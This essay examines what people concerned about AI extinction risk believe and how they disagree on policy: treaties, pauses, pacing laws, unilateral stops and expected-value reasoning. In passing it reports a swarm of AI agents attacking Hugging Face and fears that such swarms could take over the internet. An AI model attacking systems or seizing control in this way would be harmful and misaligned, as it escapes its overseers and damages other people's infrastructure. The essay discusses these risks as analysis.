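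In 2021, while discussing his survey of AI risk researchers, Rob Bensinger suggested that pessimists tend to understate their views in public. Someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. He thought the same pressure had led scientists and institutions to play down COVID-19 in early 2020. Pessimists may also keep quiet because they fear starting a panic, which could lead to bad laws or make rival developers hurry. Some may not want to spend the extra time it takes to defend an unusual view.

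One respondent to the anonymous survey of August 2020 described feeling this pressure. They wanted to give some claims a 65 percent probability but expected reputable colleagues to say 10 percent. They gave their real answers but felt uneasy, because they were afraid of making themselves or the field look weird. They had also noticed that, when forecasting in conversation how soon powerful AI would arrive, they unintentionally gave lower numbers if they thought the listener would find a high one off-putting.

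Bensinger's theory predicts that anonymous surveys should give higher numbers than signed public estimates, but the evidence is mixed. His own survey gave higher numbers than most of about fifteen earlier estimates that another researcher had collected. However, three other anonymous surveys, including the one in August 2020, which covered much the same field, had produced lower numbers than his, so anonymity alone can't account for the difference.

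If he is even partly right, caution among pessimists would make the outspoken ones more prominent. A researcher who privately thinks doom is 80 percent likely but tells reporters that the risk "deserves attention" leaves others to argue for the higher figure. Yudkowsky and a few people who agree with him have done most of the arguing, and have been willing to sound like cranks for twenty years.

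## What the concerned disagree about, and why their case does not need certainty

People concerned about AI risk disagree about how to respond to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty, and readers who take them to speak for the whole group may assume the rest want the same. Some do, but others want a slowdown of a few months or better defences against whatever people build, and one runs a company that makes some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Their estimates of the danger explain surprisingly little of this disagreement.

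### From a global ban to a waiting period

The strictest proposal is MIRI's draft agreement, which the United States and China would make first and other countries would join later (*Summary*, 2026). It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than ten times that many. Governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (roughly $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into sites that inspectors could monitor. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or AI chips better. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the agreement would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

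Even this agreement allows narrow AI systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and MIRI wants to use the time to work out how to design superhuman minds safely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would commit governments to preserving access to the benefits of AI that stays well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares were still recruiting supporters on the book's first anniversary in September 2026, when they gave away copies and asked for "all hands on deck".

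PauseAI (2024) made a similar proposal in October 2024. It wanted all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could guarantee their safety. One of its tests for "more powerful" was 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so the same rule today would stop nearly all work on the leading models. PauseAI accepts that alignment may turn out to be impossible, in which case the pause would never end. It also wants strong democratic control over any superintelligence, however safe, because it thinks such a system would be too powerful for a single company or country, and someone with no worries about alignment could agree.

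Dario Amodei, whose estimate is 25 percent, intends to keep building advanced AI at Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, since models then were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared using them to study alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

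Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. His 25 percent estimate was presumably, in large part, a forecast that people would choose badly.

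The day after Amodei's second essay appeared, Eli Lifland argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it didn't go far enough. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group known for the *AI 2027* scenario. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then a serious attempt at a deal with China. He would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

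Lifland's group has modelled how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would gain about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The two men also disagree about how much time is necessary. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably unavoidable.

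Vitalik Buterin, who puts the chance of doom at 12 percent, would rather steer technology than halt it. He calls his approach "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people from dangerous ones, and he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to do this. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that in January 2025 he also suggested stronger measures, including making the users, deployers and developers of AI answerable for its safety and preparing a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale hardware. Emmett Shear, in the post that Waite reproduced, favours speeding up nearly everything except human-level AI.

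### Why the same probability can lead to different policies

Amodei's estimate is about twice Buterin's, although they may not have been estimating quite the same event. Yet Amodei is building the technology, and Buterin is alarmed by the idea that safety-minded companies should race to build it first. An estimate of the risk on the present course doesn't show how much a given policy would change that risk.

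Suppose two people both put the risk at 25 percent and are asked whether the most careful AI company should stop work. One expects less careful rivals to take its place, which would raise the risk to 27 percent. The other expects the company's example to persuade rivals and governments to stop too, which would lower the risk to 20 percent. They would therefore give the company opposite advice, even though they agree on P(doom).

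In November 2026, people concerned about AI risk argued about whether careful AI companies should stop unilaterally. Scott Alexander (2026) describes two plans in *Against SURA*. In Plan A, governments agree on a global pause, ideally for decades. In Plan C, governments don't agree, so the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then stop and use their lead to do alignment research with nearly superintelligent systems. They release the result just before reckless competitors catch up. Alexander thinks humanity's chances are best under Plan A, but he wants to keep Plan C as a backup. He therefore opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the demand that careful companies stop at once and their worried employees resign, whatever anyone else does.

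Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and needs a very good reason not to. He treated this partly as a moral rule, so it doesn't depend on calculating which choice has the best expected result. He also thought he and Alexander differed less in practice than it seemed, since both support a global pause.

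In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the proposal. He describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if nobody follows its example. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C itself. He says it amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the AI race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up a dangerous technology so that they can reach it before the bad guys. He does not fit the depiction of doomers as certain, since he claims only "medium confidence" in his own views and thinks anyone with more than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

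None of the four relied on certainty. Irving's estimate is about 50 percent, and Mowshowitz's argument requires only that disaster might happen. They disagree about how companies and governments would react to a pause, and about whether it is right to take part in a dangerous project to make it safer.

They agree more about preparing to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. It refers to "a real risk" that AI will advance too fast for people to understand or control, and gives no probability. The employees asked for the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, and that option can be worth having even for someone who doubts it will be needed. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic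 but writes in a personal capacity, takes a similar position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He lists the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it as one of three things the world needs, alongside better safety methods and better ways to measure risk.

### What the summit's attendees wanted more of

The February 2026 summit survey also asked where the field should put its resources. Respondents most clearly favored more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73 percent) wanted more or much more work on this, and the average was +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

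The average for takeover by misaligned AI, the danger people usually associate with doomers, was −0.14, a slight lean towards doing less. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards doing more.

The organisers asked respondents to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Respondents favoured advocacy, government policy, pressure on companies and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen options.

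The answers on priorities are less reliable than the answers on risk. Some respondents may have read the memos promoting work on human power grabs before they answered. The question was also ambiguous because it asked about changes to current spending. A critic suspected that some respondents had voted for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget. A person who wants a smaller increase for work on misaligned AI may still consider it the greatest danger but think it already gets the largest share. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another complained that the list had no separate entry for a pause in AI development, which they would have marked "much more".

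### Acting on a small probability

Timothy Gowers advises the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, although he describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular view of the risk. In January 2025 he took the sceptical side in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was recorded but never released. He now thinks that most of his arguments were typical of a newcomer and that informed people had answered them long before. This persuaded him that the question deserved more work, though he did not adopt Yudkowsky's forecast. He bases his decision to help on a short calculation.

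About 8.3 billion people are alive. If some measure lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives it saves is:

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

"Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the measure makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. The starting risk doesn't appear in the calculation, so lowering it from 90 to 89.9 percent saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 1 to 0.9 percent. The argument therefore applies equally to Yudkowsky and to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. The cut has to be in percentage points, because removing a thousandth of a 10 percent risk lowers it by only 0.01 points and saves about 830,000 lives in expectation.

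Gowers counts only people now alive. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, accuses the movement of justifying suffering today for the sake of the 10⁵⁸ minds that might exist in the distant future, a number he takes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some people concerned about AI risk do give great weight to future generations. But they don't need to, because a small reduction in the risk would be very valuable even if only the present population counted.

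The calculation leaves out what the measure costs, and for a pause the cost may also include lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives, and to make up for that it would have to lower the risk of extinction by:

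30 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.36 percentage points

On this crude reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile for someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent if it removes about one twenty-eighth of that risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent, which is less than the reduction needed to justify a year of lost cures, so even a delay that removed all of the risk would not be worthwhile for them. Whether to slow down can therefore depend on whether the risk is 0.12 or 10 percent, but it matters much less whether the risk is 10 or 99 percent. Counting future generations, or assuming that AI prevents fewer deaths, would strengthen the case for delay.

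*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which a benevolent planner decides how much risk humanity should accept in exchange for the enormous growth that AI could bring. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not be brought to zero. The result reverses only if there is no upper limit to how much better extra wealth can make life at any given moment, because then a rich enough future can outweigh a real chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would spend heavily on safety. The model can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is, but it shows that the case for spending money to prevent it doesn't depend on thinking it likely.

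### Whether 10 percent makes someone a doomer

This suggests a good defence of the label. A person who would restrict one of the most promising technologies in history over a 10 percent risk is plainly very alarmed, and "doomer" is a reasonable word for them. On this view, objecting that they aren't certain is pedantic.

The public seems to hear it that way too. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't yet know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios also noted that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. That is hardly less alarming, since nobody would let a new plane carry passengers if its maker were that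 uncertain about it.

Whether the defence works depends on which of the three senses of "doomer" is meant. In the "plausible" sense, a person who wants restrictions because of a 10 percent risk is a doomer, and can object only to the word's tone. In the "highly probable" sense, the same person isn't one, because they think humanity will probably survive. In the "inevitable" sense, the defence is self-defeating, because nobody would want restrictions they thought were useless.

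The aircraft comparison also supports only the weakest sense. A passenger who refuses to board because of a one-in-ten chance of a crash still expects the plane to land safely. An airline that told reporters the passenger was sure of a crash would be wrong, however frightened the passenger was. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *the technology bucket error* similarly argues that someone can think an amazing and abundant future with AI is 90 percent likely and still find the other 10 percent far too high, especially since changing course afterwards would be so difficult.

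In its weakest sense, the word "doomer" also covers too many people to single out a faction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. A critic who uses the word this broadly can't also describe doomers as a fringe movement with a single plan.

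Amodei says that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" when it warns about risks, yet in January he applied the word himself to those who think doom is inevitable or treat AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme action without enough evidence, and caused a backlash. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using the word to place himself in a sensible middle and to discredit anyone who spoke more plainly. Both complaints may be fair. Amodei at least specifies which belief he means, but because he adds "quasi-religious", his definition can also cover people who have never claimed that doom is inevitable.

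### What neither side has answered

Showing that doom isn't certain does little to answer someone who puts its probability at 10 percent. Amodei, for example, thinks the pessimists mistake a vague theory about power-seeking for proof. He says real models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly, and they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. If he is right, the case for near-certainty is much weaker. But he also says that models are unpredictable, that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that this could threaten humanity once they are powerful enough. He rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but still considers it a real danger.

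To rebut the case for concern, a critic has to argue that the risk is low or that the proposed remedies would make it worse. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes both arguments. He accepts that AI could kill everyone but sees no realistic way for it to happen in the next three years. He also argues that careful companies need a lead over their rivals to take expensive precautions, so if the leaders paused, companies that take more risks would overtake them. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His claim about the next three years contradicts Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control in that time at 15 percent.

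Other critics reply that nobody has to disprove a number that has no solid basis. If 10 percent is only a feeling, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it can't justify imposing heavy burdens on people who don't share it. Haldar thinks one such burden, a moratorium, would require a worldwide police state that watched every data centre and chip factory, and eventually all computation. He prefers the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists themselves agreed on limits to genetic research.

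MIRI's agreement is milder than Haldar predicts in one respect, since its limit of 16 H100s would exempt most household and personal computing. He is nearly right in other respects, because inspectors would monitor chip factories and governments would forbid some kinds of research. His alternative is voluntary restraint, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which makes such restraint much harder to keep up.

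In January, Amodei conceded to such critics that rules can destroy economic value, often backfire, and bind people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He therefore wanted limited rules at first, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. The commentary on the book website's draft treaty rejects that approach, because its writers aren't confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. People can support less burdensome measures such as outside testing without choosing between these views, but they have to choose when deciding on a halt.

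For Amodei, the stronger evidence came within eight months, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so waiting did little harm in that case. But the next warning may do more harm, or there may not be another warning at all.
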